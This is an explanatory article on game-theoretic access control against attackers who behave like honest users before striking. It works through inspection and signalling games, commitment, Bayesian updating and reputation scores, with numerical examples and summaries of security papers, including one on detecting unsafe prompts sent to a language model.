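# Access Control Against Attackers Who First Behave Like Honest Users

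## The setting: users who may be honest or may be waiting to attack

Access control is the part of a computer service that decides which requests to answer and which to refuse. Most access control uses permissions. An administrator lists who may do what, and software checks each request against the list. This works when attackers lack permission, or when a harmful request looks different from a permitted one. It offers little protection against a user who has legitimate access, behaves like an honest customer for months, and then sends one harmful request at a time they choose. The provider cannot identify that user in advance, and treating everyone as a suspect burdens the honest majority.

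Researchers study this problem as a mathematical game, in which each party chooses based on what the other is likely to do. The parties are the user and the defender, which may be a security team or software acting for one.

### One round after another

Each user is either honest or malicious before making the first request, and the defender has no control over which. Game theorists call this the user's type, which only the user knows. They say that "nature" draws the type, meaning that it is honest or malicious with some fixed probability.

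Each round begins when the user sends a request. An honest user sends whatever their work requires, while a malicious user can send either a request that looks honest (mimicry) or a harmful one. The first harmful request after a phase of mimicry is called the strike. The defender sees the request and the account's record so far, then serves the request, blocks it, or inspects it first. Inspection uses resources, catches some attacks, and wrongly blocks some honest requests. Both sides then receive their payoffs, and the round is added to the record before the next one begins. The defender's rule for choosing a response based on what it has seen so far is its access policy.

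The record contains requests, responses and any harm discovered so far, but not users' intentions. When the defender serves an attack request, the resulting harm may take a while to appear there.

Models define a round differently. *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games* (2022) describes a database that first verifies the visitor's permission, a step that "does not necessarily ensure security", and then raises an alert that depends on the kind of data requested. The defender decides whether to warn the visitor and whether to audit, and may randomize. A visitor who sees the warning can carry on or leave. The game runs over many rounds because the same attacker can come back or try another part of the database.

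### Why a permission list fails

Phones are a clear example. Their operating systems strictly control access to the camera, the microphone and GPS. In 2019 they put almost no controls on the accelerometer, the gyroscope or the ambient light sensor, and every installed app could read these by default. There was a good reason to allow this, because gyroscope data lets an app turn its display when the owner turns the phone, and the light sensor is used to set the screen's brightness. But the same readings can also reveal private information. *Analyzing Defense Strategies Against Mobile Information Leakages* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an app that infers banking credentials from sensor data and uses them for theft.

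They find problems with each of the obvious rules. Blocking the sensors, or limiting how often apps can read them, harms the apps that need them. A separate fixed policy for each app soon becomes too much for a phone owner to manage. Such a policy also gives no protection against a malicious app that has gained legitimate access, because the app requests only data it is allowed to read and so does not violate the policy. This last objection applies to fixed policies in any service.

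The defender has only circumstantial evidence of an app's type. Kumari and colleagues classify requests as normal or suspicious by their timing, frequency, sampling rate and relevance to the service the app advertises. Neither label proves whether the app is honest or malicious, because an honest app may have a good reason to request unusually fine-grained data, and Kumari and colleagues assume that a malicious app can imitate an honest one perfectly. In their model, the defender can only allow or block, with no option to run a separate check.

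The same difficulty arises without sensors. Suppose a network operator runs a fast lane for urgent traffic and lets clients mark their own requests as urgent. An ambulance dispatcher and a client who wants to clog the lane can set the same mark. The operator could investigate every claim, but that would delay the dispatcher's requests, which can't wait. A malicious client might make modest, plausible claims for months before using the lane to crowd everyone else out.

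Machine-learning services face a version of this problem when they return explanations with their predictions. *A Game-theoretic Understanding of Repeated Explanations in ML Models* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2022) describes a service in which a customer submits an input and receives a predicted label, with scores for how much each feature contributed to it. The customer cannot download the model. Explanations help honest customers understand the prediction, but they also leak information about the model's inner workings. A malicious customer frames queries to resemble honest ones and deviates "when the moment (state) is right". The service can add noise to the explanation as an option between serving and blocking the customer, and it adds more noise the less it trusts the customer.

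### Belief, cost and equilibrium

A defender who cannot observe the type has to work with a probability. Its *belief* is the probability it assigns, given the record, to the account being malicious. For a new account the belief is simply the share of malicious accounts in the population. After that the defender revises it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. (In the 2022 game Kumari and colleagues track the probability that the customer is honest, so a value of 1 in their notation corresponds to a belief of 0.)

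A *false block* is an honest request that the defender refuses. It is one part of the *quality-of-service cost*, which covers everything honest users lose because of the defender's precautions: refusals, waits during checks, limits on use, and degraded answers such as noisy explanations. In the sensor game, the defender is penalized for blocking an honest app because it acts for the phone's owner, who loses a working app. Without some penalty for false blocks, the problem would be trivial, since the defender could block everyone.

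An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each side, such that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Consider a single round in which checking is a small burden compared with the damage of an attack, and getting caught hurts the attacker badly. If the defender never checks, malicious users attack, which gives the defender a reason to check. But if the defender always checks, malicious users hold back, the checks find nothing, and the defender would do better to stop checking. In equilibrium, therefore, both sides must choose at random, with the defender checking some of the time and the attacker attacking some of the time. When one side also has a hidden type, game theorists require the defender's belief about that type to follow from the two strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

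Under *commitment*, the defender fixes its policy first and the attacker responds to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. A committed defender can keep checking after the attacks have stopped, which the uncommitted defender in the previous paragraph had no reason to do. A real provider can commit in this way only if the attacker learns the policy and believes that the provider will stick to it.

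*Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (2022) models evasion both as a Stackelberg game and as a signalling game. In a signalling game, an informed party moves first, and an uninformed party responds to what it sees. The attacker in the paper's signalling game knows the user's type and distorts the message before it reaches the detector. The attacker incurs a penalty for the distortion, so it has to weigh how much to distort.

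### Intrusions and stolen accounts

One-shot intrusion is a simpler problem because the defender has no earlier conduct to interpret. An outsider sends a hostile request, and the defender either catches it or misses it. Classical intrusion detection also has a policy that defines authorized use, so a breach shows up as a departure from that policy. Kumari and colleagues say the sensor problem differs in this respect, since no system or user policy defines correct use of a gyroscope.

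A stolen account is harder to distinguish from a waiting attacker, because the two can leave identical logs, with a long run of harmless requests followed by a harmful one. In the 2022 model-query game, the user's type is fixed at the start and the same user sends every query, so an attacker may choose the first query to prepare for the hundredth. When an account is stolen, the early requests came from the honest owner, so they are good evidence about the owner but no evidence about the thief.

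The threat of losing an account may also deter a waiting attacker more than a thief who has stolen one. An account's *standing* is the value to its holder of continued access through it, which the holder loses when caught. A waiting attacker has spent time building that standing and may want to keep it. A thief has not, and when the provider closes a stolen account, most of the loss falls on the owner. It is therefore sensible for the provider to return a stolen account to its owner, but to close a waiting attacker's account permanently once the attacker is exposed.

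### A running example

Some arithmetic helps to keep these quantities apart. The provider below is invented, and its round numbers come from no real service.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of accounts that are malicious | 2% |
| Provider's loss from an attack it serves | $10,000 |
| Cost of one check | $1 |
| Share of attacks that a check catches | 80% |
| Share of honest requests that a check wrongly blocks | 2% |
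| Cost of each false block | $5 |
| Attacker's gain from a successful attack | $1,000 |
| Attacker's loss of standing when caught | $4,000 |

Two unrelated quantities in this setting are both 2%. One is the share of accounts that are malicious, which is 200 out of 10,000. The other is the share of honest requests that the check wrongly refuses. If the provider checked one request from each of the 9,800 honest accounts, it would refuse 196 of them, which would cost $980 on top of the price of the checks.

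The 80% applies only to attacks, so it is not the chance that a check exposes a malicious account. While a malicious user is mimicking an honest one, their requests contain nothing harmful to find, and a check treats them as it would honest requests.

A successful attack costs the provider ten times what it earns the attacker, so the provider may find it worth spending far more on prevention than the attacker stands to gain. The $4,000 figure is the most sensitive to assumptions. It assumes that the holder values the account and cannot easily replace it. For an attacker who can open another account in a minute, the true figure might be close to zero.

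### Where the framing comes from

Signalling games began in economics, and Kumari and colleagues take the standard form from a 1987 paper by Cho and Kreps. They also name two earlier security papers on intrusion detection in mobile ad hoc networks, where devices connect to one another without fixed infrastructure. Patcha and Park set up such a game in 2004 but did not derive its equilibria. In 2006, Liu, Comaniciu and Man derived the mixed-strategy equilibria of a similar game in which the defender updated its belief during play. But they assumed that a regular user is never malicious, which, according to Kumari and colleagues, left false positives out of the game.

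By 2019 the approach had spread. *Strategic Defense against Stealthy Link Flooding Attacks* (2019) lists earlier uses in intrusion detection, in deception with decoys, and in contests between a target and someone trying to fingerprint it. It introduces them by remarking that in many security settings the defender cannot clearly tell whether a message comes from a benign user or an attacker. Its own use of a signalling game rests on a narrower reason, the belief that such a game can accurately model the changing, unnoticeable behaviour of stealthy link flooding.

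The sensor-access game of the same year let honest apps send suspicious requests and penalized the defender for blocking them. A repeated version of the game followed, but it does not yet model an attacker who waits. In the case analysed, the malicious app mixes normal and suspicious requests throughout, while the honest app departs from its usual behaviour to get better performance. The defender responds by blocking every request.

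The waiting attacker becomes central in the 2022 game on model queries, which analyses when a malicious customer should stop imitating honest ones and when the system should block a customer it suspects. *Towards a Game-theoretic Understanding of Explanation-based Membership Inference Attacks* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2024) applies this game to an attack in which the customer tries to establish whether a given record was in the model's training data. Honest customers in the 2022 game send only queries that look innocent, but in the 2024 game they may send the same queries as a malicious customer for a different purpose. This is probably closer to how real services are used, and it gives the defender less evidence for telling the two apart.

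Kumari, Jadliwala and Maiti worked on all three games, so the similarity between the games is not independent evidence that the framing is right. The continuous-time mathematics is older, though. The 2024 paper traces similar models to economic work on stock prices, market trading, and limit pricing, in which an established firm keeps prices low to discourage a rival from entering the market. Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues (2025) published the membership-inference game as a Springer book chapter under the same title.

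## Whether to check a request: detection cost against quality of service

Suppose one request has arrived, and the provider can either serve it straight away or check it first. Let *x* be the chance that this request is an attack. A check catches a share *d* of attacks, and an attack that gets through does damage *D*, so checking prevents an expected loss of x·d·D. Against that, the check costs *c*. If the request is honest, which has probability 1 − x, the check wrongly blocks it with probability *f*, and each false block costs *h*. The provider should therefore check when

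x·d·D > c + (1 − x)·f·h

The last term is how much the check reduces quality of service. Requests that an attacker makes while behaving like an honest user count as honest here. Solving for x gives a threshold of (c + f·h) / (d·D + f·h).

In the running example, the left side is $8,000 times x, and the right side is $1 for the check plus up to 10 cents for false blocks. They are equal at x = 1.1/8000.1, or about one attack in 7,270 requests. At that rate, the provider makes about 9,090 checks for every attack it catches, at a cost of $9,090. It also refuses about 182 honest requests, which costs about $910. The total is $10,000, the damage from one attack. A check can therefore be worth making even when almost every request it refuses is honest.

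The x in this rule is not the belief, which concerns the account. Suppose malicious accounts send 2% of all requests. If they attack once in every thousand requests, only one request in 50,000 is an attack, and the provider should serve everything unchecked. If they attack every time, x is 2%, and a check that costs about $1.10 saves $160 on average. (The next section covers how the belief changes as the record grows.)

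The provider can also refuse a request. Refusing stops every attack, whereas checking misses one in five, but each honest request refused costs $5. With the example's figures, refusing becomes cheaper than checking once x passes about one in 514. This upper boundary is less reliable than the lower one, because the $5 covers only a single refusal, and an honest customer who is refused every time will probably leave.

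### How the attacker responds

So far x has been a given number, but attackers choose how often to strike. Suppose the provider checks a random share *p* of requests, so that it catches a strike with probability p·d. The attacker gains *G* from a successful strike and loses standing worth *L* when the provider catches it. On average a strike is worth

(1 − p·d)·G − p·d·L

to the attacker. If mimicry earns nothing, the attacker is indifferent between the two when this expression equals zero, which happens at

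p = G / (d·(G + L))

With a gain of $1,000, lost standing of $4,000 and a catch rate of 80%, p is 25%. The provider then catches one strike in five. An attacker who keeps striking succeeds four times on average, gaining $4,000, before losing an account worth $4,000.

In equilibrium, both the provider and the attackers choose at random. The provider checks 25% of requests, and one request in 7,270 is an attack. At that attack rate, the provider does equally well by checking or not checking. If malicious accounts send 2% of all requests, each one attacks in about one of every 145 requests it sends and behaves like an honest user in the rest.

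At that attack rate, checking and not checking cost the provider the same, so its cost per request equals the cost of serving every request without checking, which is $10,000 times 1.1/8000.1, or about $1.375.

In equilibrium, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, so the checking rate does not depend on the damage D. If an attack did ten times as much damage, the provider would still check 25% of requests, attacks would be about a tenth as frequent, and the cost per request would stay close to $1.375. Making checks cheaper would also reduce the number of attacks without changing the checking rate.

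### What a commitment is worth

A provider does much better if it can commit to a checking rate slightly above 25% and malicious users know this. A strike then loses them money on average, so they stop. The provider pays only for checks and false blocks, which cost about a quarter of $1.10, or $0.275, per request. The table compares this with the alternatives, again assuming that malicious accounts send 2% of requests.

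| Policy | Share checked | Attacks attempted per million requests | Provider's cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve everything unchecked | 0% | 20,000 | $200 |
| Equilibrium without commitment | 25% | about 137 | about $1.375 |
| Commit to checking everything | 100% | 0 | $1.10 |
| Commit to slightly more than 25% | just over 25% | 0 | about $0.275 |

The provider checks almost the same share of requests in the second row as in the last. Per million requests, it spends about $275,000 on checks and false blocks in both cases. Without commitment, it also loses about $1.1 million to 110 successful attacks, and only the prospect of such attacks makes it willing to keep checking. Even a promise to check every request costs less than the equilibrium.

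With these figures, commitment cuts the provider's cost to about a fifth. That fraction is close to G/(G + L), so it depends almost entirely on the attacker's potential gain G and loss L. The larger L is relative to G, the more the provider saves by committing.

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (*Inspection games*, 2002) trace the field to the analysis of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s and describe later applications in auditing and environmental surveillance. They treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which somebody may be trying to influence the result. They call the inspector's commitment "leadership".

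An announced checking rate deters malicious users only if they can observe it and believe it will last. They have reason to doubt that it will, since the provider could save $275,000 per million requests by quietly ending the checks once the attacks have stopped. Users may also be unable to tell whether the provider checked a request that went through normally, so they learn the rate only slowly from using the service. Published figures from an outside auditor would probably help, as would software that picks which requests to check and that staff cannot easily override. The choice of requests also has to be unpredictable, because an average rate of 25% does not deter an attacker who can tell which requests the provider will skip.

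All this assumes a single checking rate for everyone. Rules that depend on an account's history can do better, and a later section covers them.

### When attacks come in different sizes

In the running example, every strike is worth the same, but real attackers can often choose between a small, inconspicuous attack and a large one. In online advertising, for example, the owner of a fraudulent website can collect money for fake clicks on cheap keywords, which attract little attention, or on expensive ones.

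In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio analyse a single-round game in which the defender faces an attacker with some probability and otherwise an ordinary user. The ordinary user's behaviour follows a fixed distribution known to both sides. The attacker chooses a pattern of activity, and more harmful patterns bring larger rewards. The defender chooses a rule for labelling patterns as attacks and is penalised for false alarms. A detected attacker keeps the reward but receives a fixed penalty, which represents the future attacks it can no longer make.

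They find that the defender needs only simple rules that flag any pattern whose reward to an attacker exceeds some cutoff. In most cases the defender must choose the cutoff at random, because an attacker who knew it would stay just below it. In their numerical example, a user accesses a target up to 100 times. Each access is worth 1 to an attacker, and the penalty for detection is 120. Over the range where the defender randomizes, each extra access raises the probability of detection by 1/120. This raises the expected penalty by 1, which cancels the gain from the extra access, so the attacker does equally well with any number of accesses in that range.

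The attacker copies the ordinary users' distribution, but only among the more rewarding patterns. In the example, one user in five is an attacker and a false alarm costs 140. Within the randomized range, the attacker uses each pattern about 4.7 times as often as an ordinary user does. By Bayes' rule, a user at any level in that range therefore has a 54% chance of being an attacker. At that probability, the defender is indifferent between flagging the user and letting them through, just as the provider was at one in 7,270.

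Commitment would not help the defender in this game. Apart from false alarms, the defender gains exactly what the attacker loses, so the attacker's best reply to any policy is also the worst one for the defender. Dritsoula and colleagues show that the equilibrium strategy already gives the defender the best payoff it can guarantee itself. The provider in the running example, by contrast, gains nothing by catching a strike and loses ten times what the attacker gains from a successful one. It would much rather face no strikes at all, and commitment is valuable to it because it prevents them.

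### The sensor-access game

In the sensor-access game on phones, the defender can only allow or block an app's request, which may look normal or suspicious. A suspicious request gives both honest and malicious apps more useful data but takes more processing. The defender gains β by blocking a malicious app, loses φ by allowing one, and loses κ by blocking an honest one.

Kumari and colleagues show that the defender should block when the belief is at least κ/(β + κ + φ). This is the one-request rule applied to a "check" that costs nothing, catches every attack and blocks every honest request. In the running example (β = 0, φ = $10,000 and κ = $5), the threshold is about one in 2,000.

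There is no equilibrium in which the two types of app send different requests. If only malicious apps sent suspicious requests, the defender would block those and allow the normal ones, so a malicious app would switch to normal requests. The same argument applies with the two kinds of request swapped. In the remaining equilibria, the requests do little to help the defender. In the table below, "threshold" means κ/(β + κ + φ).

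| What the apps send | What the defender does | When this is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both types send the same kind of request | Blocks everything | The share of malicious apps is at or above the threshold |
| Both types send suspicious requests | Allows everything | The share is at or below the threshold, and the extra data is worth its extra processing cost to both types |
| Both types send normal requests | Allows everything | The share is at or below the threshold, and the extra data is not worth more than its extra processing cost to either type |
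| Both types send the same kind of request | Allows that kind and blocks the other | The share is at or below the threshold |
| Honest apps send one kind, malicious apps mix | Blocks everything | The belief after the honest apps' kind of request is at or above the threshold |
| Malicious apps send one kind, honest apps mix | Allows everything | The belief after the malicious apps' kind of request is at or below the threshold, and the extra data is worth almost exactly its extra cost to both types |

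The fourth row includes a strange case in which every app sends suspicious requests and the defender would block a normal one. Few phone makers would want this policy, but it can be an equilibrium because Bayes' rule does not restrict what the defender believes after a request that no app sends. The defender may therefore treat a normal request as a sign of malice.

Kumari and colleagues also describe a fully mixed equilibrium, in which both types of app and the defender all choose at random. The defender must be indifferent after either kind of request, so its belief that the app is malicious must equal the threshold in both cases. These two beliefs average out to the share of malicious apps in the population, so the equilibrium exists only if that share happens to equal the threshold too. The paper's numerical example uses beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4, which are consistent with Bayes' rule but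 can't both make the defender indifferent.

In every equilibrium that doesn't depend on such a coincidence, the defender either allows all the apps it sees or blocks all of them. If 2% of apps are malicious and the threshold is one in 2,000, it would block them all. This is partly because the defender loses as much by allowing a malicious app's normal request as by allowing a suspicious one, even though Kumari and colleagues say that normal requests probably give the app too little data for its attack. In the running example, by contrast, mimicry is harmless, so a malicious user can lower the danger by attacking less often, and the provider can keep serving everyone. How strict an access policy should be therefore depends heavily on whether mimicry itself does damage.

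The simulations vary the share of malicious apps and average 500 runs for each point. When both types send suspicious requests, the payoffs of the honest apps and the defender fall at first as the malicious share rises, while the malicious apps' payoff grows. Past a certain share, all three trends reverse. Honest apps then do better even though the defender has started blocking, which would make sense if each payoff is an average over all the runs, including those in which the app was of the other type. As the malicious share rises, fewer runs contain an honest app to block. In the fully mixed case, the payoffs fluctuate because the simulation draws the players' probabilities at random instead of using equilibrium values.

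In the repeated version, the simulation resets the strategies every 100 stages. Within each interval, the honest app's payoff rises, then drops once the blocking begins. Honest apps still get a higher total payoff than malicious ones, which is the result Kumari and colleagues wanted. They conclude that the simulations validate the theory, but the simulations used no real apps or phones, so they test only the algebra.

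### Allocating detectors in a language-model service

Some users send a language model prompts designed to make it produce unsafe content. A provider can run a smaller program, called a detector, to look for these prompts before the model answers, but checking every prompt takes time and computing power. *Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems* (Huang, Meng and Jia, 2025) treats the choice of which prompts to inspect as a game over several stages.

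In this system, users send prompts to nearby "edge" servers, which forward them to a language model in the cloud. Honest users choose the server that will answer fastest, while malicious users choose a server to burden. Each server's owner then decides which waiting prompts to run through the detector. The server refuses any prompt the detector flags, so the cloud model doesn't have to process it.

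At each stage, the server's owner uses Bayes' rule to update a belief about each prompt, based on the latest detection result and how closely the new prompt resembles examples in a database of benign and malicious prompts. To decide how many prompts to inspect, the algorithm adds them one at a time and stops when the extra cost of inspecting one more passes a set limit. A solver then spreads the inspections across the queue. This resembles the one-request threshold, except that detector capacity is limited, so inspecting one prompt leaves less capacity for the others.

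The detector caught 84% of malicious prompts in two test sets and 97% in a third. Huang and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged prompts that were malicious, but not the false-block rate. Their figures imply two false alarms among 123 benign prompts in the first set, or 1.6%, and three among 27 in the third, or 11%. The rate appears to vary a lot with the kind of prompt, though these samples are small. More than half the test prompts were malicious, so in a service where attacks are rare, a much larger share of the detector's alarms would be false.

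In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues ran three edge servers and a cloud server with 20 users, four of them malicious, over five stages of 75 seconds. They compared their method with inspecting nothing, inspecting everything, a genetic algorithm, and their own method without the database. Compared with inspecting nothing, their method reduced honest users' waiting time per token (a word or piece of a word) by about 16.24%. It also reduced average memory use on the graphics processors that run the models by nearly 17.7% and their average utilization by about 17.87%.

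So inspection made the service faster for honest users, because the model no longer spent time on prompts that the detector had removed. Inspecting every prompt also beat inspecting none. Checking can thus improve quality of service when attacks take up a lot of shared capacity. They probably did in this experiment, where a fifth of the users were malicious and sent harmful prompts at random. The percentages compare the method with no inspection, so they overstate what the game adds to a service that already inspects every prompt. The database clearly helped, because without it the method relied on past results and often misjudged benign prompts from malicious users, which made honest users wait longer.

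The experiment is less informative about deterrence. Its malicious users mix benign and harmful prompts at random, so they don't choose when to attack, and they have no account to lose. The system minimizes a combination of honest users' waiting time and use of computing resources, but leaves out the harm done by unsafe answers. A provider more worried about leaked personal data than about processor load would want to inspect more prompts than this method selects.

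### Payoffs that nobody measures well

All these results depend on numbers that are hard to obtain. A provider can measure the cost of a check and estimate the false-block rate by reviewing a sample of refusals. The catch rate is harder to estimate because missed attacks may never appear in the records. The attacker's gain and standing are harder still, since only the attacker knows them. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that both sides know all the payoffs, and Kumari and colleagues assume that the payoffs in their model have been scaled to a common range.

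Standing matters most in the running example. The next table shows how the checking rate needed for deterrence changes with standing when the other figures stay the same.

| Standing lost when caught | Checking rate at which the attacker is indifferent |
|---|---|
| $8,000 | 14% |
| $4,000 | 25% |
| $2,000 | 42% |
| $1,000 | 62.5% |
| $250 | 100% |
| Less than $250 | No rate is high enough |

When the provider misjudges what standing is worth to an attacker, checking too few requests costs it far more than checking too many. Suppose it commits to checking just over 25% of requests, but standing is actually worth $3,500. A strike then earns the attacker about $100 on average, so every malicious user strikes, and the provider loses about $160 a request until it catches them and closes their accounts. Checking 40% would have cost $0.44 a request, only 16.5 cents more, and would have deterred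 anyone with more than $2,125 to lose.

A provider can also use the formula in reverse, by picking a checking rate it can sustain and working out which attackers that rate would deter. It then doesn't have to guess what a typical account is worth to an attacker. This also works better when attackers differ from one another, a case that Dritsoula and colleagues leave out because their method of solving the game fails with two or more types of strategic attacker.

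The assumed $5 cost of a false block is equally questionable. It adds only 10 cents to the cost of a check, but if a wrongly blocked customer cost the provider $500, false blocks would add $10 to every check. The one-request threshold would rise to about one in 730, and the committed policy would cost about $2.75 a request, ten times as much as before. The checking rate given by the attacker's formula would still be 25%, because the formula leaves out honest users' losses.

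Once the provider has committed, the damage from an attack affects whether deterrence is worthwhile, but not how much checking it requires. If checks catch 80% of attacks, an attacker who stands to lose less than $250 will strike even if the provider checks every request. People who can open a new account for free are in that position.

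## What a clean history tells the defender

The last section applied one checking rate to every account. Most providers would rather check a customer who signed up yesterday than one who has sent harmless requests for three years. Whether that makes sense depends on how much a provider can infer about the customer's type from those three years.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here using odds, the probability that an account is malicious divided by the probability that it is honest. For a new account in the running example, the odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Each clean request multiplies the odds by the probability that a malicious account would send a clean request at that point, divided by the probability that an honest account would. Honest accounts never attack, so the second probability is 1. If malicious accounts attack with probability 10% on each request, each clean request multiplies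 the odds by 0.9. Twenty clean requests multiply them by 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so the odds fall to about 1 to 403, and the defender's belief that the account is malicious falls from 2% to about 0.25%.

Suppose malicious accounts mimic honest ones perfectly until a chosen date. Before that date, both types always send clean requests, so the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 2% however long the record grows.

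| How malicious accounts behave | Belief after 20 clean requests | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in 10% of requests | 0.25% | 0.00005% | Practically zero |
| Attack in 1% of requests | 1.64% | 0.74% | 0.013% |
| Attack in one request out of 145 | 1.75% | 1.01% | 0.064% |
| Mimic until some date after the 500th request | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The third row uses the attack rate from the equilibrium without commitment. At that rate, about 100 clean requests halve the defender's belief that the user is an attacker.

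A real population probably contains both impatient and patient attackers. If half the malicious accounts attack in 10% of requests and the other half wait, 20 clean requests lower the defender's belief that an account is malicious to 1.13%. More clean requests can't lower it below about 1.01%, because a clean record is evidence only against attackers who would already have attacked. Near that limit, almost all the malicious accounts with clean records are waiting.

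The same point follows from Bayes' rule, under which the expected belief after a request equals the belief before it. With a 10% attack rate, one new account in 500 attacks on its first request, and the belief about that account rises to 100%. The belief about the others drops to 1.8%, so the average over all the accounts is still 2%. A clean request lowers the belief only because the account might have attacked instead.

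All these figures assume that the provider would have noticed an attack. At a checking rate of 25%, the provider catches only one attack in five. If it has no other way to learn of harm, twenty requests without an alarm lower its belief that the account is malicious to about 1.3%, even if malicious accounts attack 10% of the time.

### Pooling and separation

In game theory, honest and malicious users *pool* when they behave alike, so a request carries no information about who sent it. They *separate* when they behave so differently that one request reveals the sender's type. In between, malicious users copy honest ones some of the time, and each request slightly shifts the provider's belief about the sender. The sensor-access game had no separating equilibrium. A waiting attacker pools with honest users until it strikes, and by the time the strike reveals it, the provider may have lost $10,000.

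The provider can tell attackers from honest users earlier if some requests are harder for an attacker to imitate than for an honest user to send. An ambulance dispatcher who wants to use the network's fast lane can attach the number of a real emergency call with almost no effort. An attacker who wants to clog the lane would have to obtain such numbers, or invent some and hope that the operator doesn't look them up.

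Prices can have a similar effect. Suppose the provider charges $2 per request, an honest customer gets $3 worth of use from each answer, and a successful attack earns $1,000. An attacker who has no use for the answers loses $2 on every request it sends as cover. An attacker planning a single strike would not set out to send 500 such requests, because they would cost as much as the attack earns. Here the length of the record is the evidence of honesty, and its cleanness adds little. The argument fails if the attacker can resell the answers or expects to strike several times.

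Pooling also breaks down when attackers meet an opportunity so valuable that most would take it. Suppose a user had access to something that nine in ten malicious users would have taken, and left it alone. That multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by 0.1, which is slightly stronger evidence than 20 ordinary clean requests at a 10% attack rate.

Declining an opportunity to misuse access is stronger evidence of honesty when the temptation is larger. At a 25% checking rate, an opportunity worth $5,000 to an attacker is worth $3,200 on average after accounting for the $4,000 of standing the attacker may lose. A malicious user who declines it must expect something better later or suspect a trap. Declining is thus evidence against attackers with modest ambitions, but it shows little about what the user would do with an opportunity worth $500,000. A provider could plant decoy opportunities,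 but these stop being informative once attackers learn to recognize them.

### Trust scores and the on-off attack

To compute a belief, the provider has to assume something about how malicious accounts behave. Many systems avoid this by using a fixed rule to compute a trust score from the account's record. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (Kang and Wu, 2014) describes two common rules. It studies networks in which viewers pass pieces of video, called chunks, to one another, and malicious participants send corrupted ("polluted") chunks.

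One rule scores a participant by the share of its chunks that were clean. The other adds one to the number of clean chunks and two to the total before dividing, so a newcomer starts at one half. This second score is about 95% after 20 clean chunks and about 99% after 100. Bayes' rule gives the same number if we assume that each participant sends clean chunks at a fixed but unknown rate, with every rate equally likely at the start. An attacker who plans to change its behavior violates that assumption. A participant can therefore score 99% while the defender's estimate that it is an attacker stays at 2%.

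Scores like these are vulnerable to the *on-off attack*, in which a participant alternates between good and bad conduct to keep its score above the cutoff for blocking. A participant that sends one polluted chunk after every two clean ones never falls below 0.5 under either rule. Setting the cutoff near 1 would also block honest participants whose poor connections cause them to deliver damaged chunks.

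The usual remedy is to make the score fall faster than it rises. With A clean chunks and B polluted ones, Kang and Wu propose

score = e^(−ρB) · A / (A + η)

where ρ and η are positive constants. Each polluted chunk multiplies the score by e^(−ρ), while each clean chunk raises it by less than the one before. They call a score resistant to the on-off attack if a run of polluted chunks always lowers it by more than an equally long run of clean ones would raise it from the same starting point. They state that this holds whenever

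ρ > ln(1 + 1/η)

One step in the proof fails for short records when η is large. With η = 10 and ρ just above the required 0.095, a participant with one clean chunk gains about 0.076 by sending another and loses only about 0.008 by sending a polluted one. The loss exceeds the gain only once the participant has sent seven clean chunks. With η = 1, the value used in the simulations, the loss exceeds the gain from the first clean chunk on.

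Those simulations set ρ to ln 2, so each polluted chunk halves the score. Kang and Wu simulated an attacker over 50 interactions in which it sent polluted chunks 50%, 20% or 10% of the time. The 50% attacker's score fell below 0.1 within ten interactions under the new rule, but stayed above 0.5 under the share-of-clean-chunks rule. The 20% attacker stayed above 0.8 under the share-of-clean-chunks rule.

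The new rule penalizes honest participants heavily because it depends on the number of bad chunks, not their rate. In the running example, a provider that checks 25% of requests raises a false alarm on one honest request in 200. If it halved an account's score at every alarm without investigating, an honest customer would have about five alarms and a score near 3% after 1,000 requests. A malicious customer who attacked once in 145 requests would have about 6.3 alarms. Both would look untrustworthy because they had used the service for a long time.

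Kang and Wu deal with this by reducing the weight of old chunks over time, more slowly for polluted chunks than for clean ones. Honest participants can then recover from a bad connection, and nobody can rely indefinitely on good conduct from the distant past. But an attacker who knows the rate of forgiveness can also recover between attacks. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) analyses a game in which opponents remember only recent conduct, and a player can repeatedly use up and restore its reputation. These cycles occur only if the player is patient enough, since restoring a reputation means choosing an action that is less rewarding at the time. Where mimicry takes no effort or resources, restoring a reputation requires little from an attacker except time.

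Another approach is to slow the build-up of trust. Ebrahimi, Taheri Javan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Mobile Edge Caching*, consider servers that store popular content close to mobile users, some of which delete or tamper with it. The part of a server's score that comes from direct experience multiplies a user's rating by a measure of that user's credibility and by

√(s / (s + 1))

where s is the number of successful interactions between the user and the server. The factor is about 0.71 after one success and 0.95 after ten, so a malicious server needs only about ten good deliveries to escape most of the restraint. It also counts only successes, which means that bad service never lowers it. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that it prevents on-off attacks but do not simulate one.

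### Half a million good transactions

A simulation of computer-chip suppliers comes closer to the case of an attacker who waits before misbehaving. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (Valapu, Saha and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reputation score for companies that make and distribute chip components. When a component passes inspection, each seller's reputation rises by the price it received. When an authority confirms that a component is defective, the scheme divides the manufacturer's reputation by a fixed number and penalizes the distributors who handled the component.

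The simulation covers three kinds of supplier, each across one million transactions. A benign supplier has a defect rate of 1 in 1,000. A malicious one has a rate of 1.5 or 2 in 1,000 throughout. The third kind behaves like the benign supplier for the first 500,000 transactions and like a malicious one for the rest. For each supplier, the simulation tracks reputation and normalized reputation, which is the reputation divided by what the supplier would have earned without any defects.

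After enough transactions, the supplier that turned malicious has roughly the same reputation on both measures as one that was malicious from the start. This is because a reputation tends to settle where the average gain between defects equals the loss from a defect, and that level depends on the current defect rate and very little on conduct long ago. Valapu and colleagues conclude that turning malicious brings no long-term advantage.

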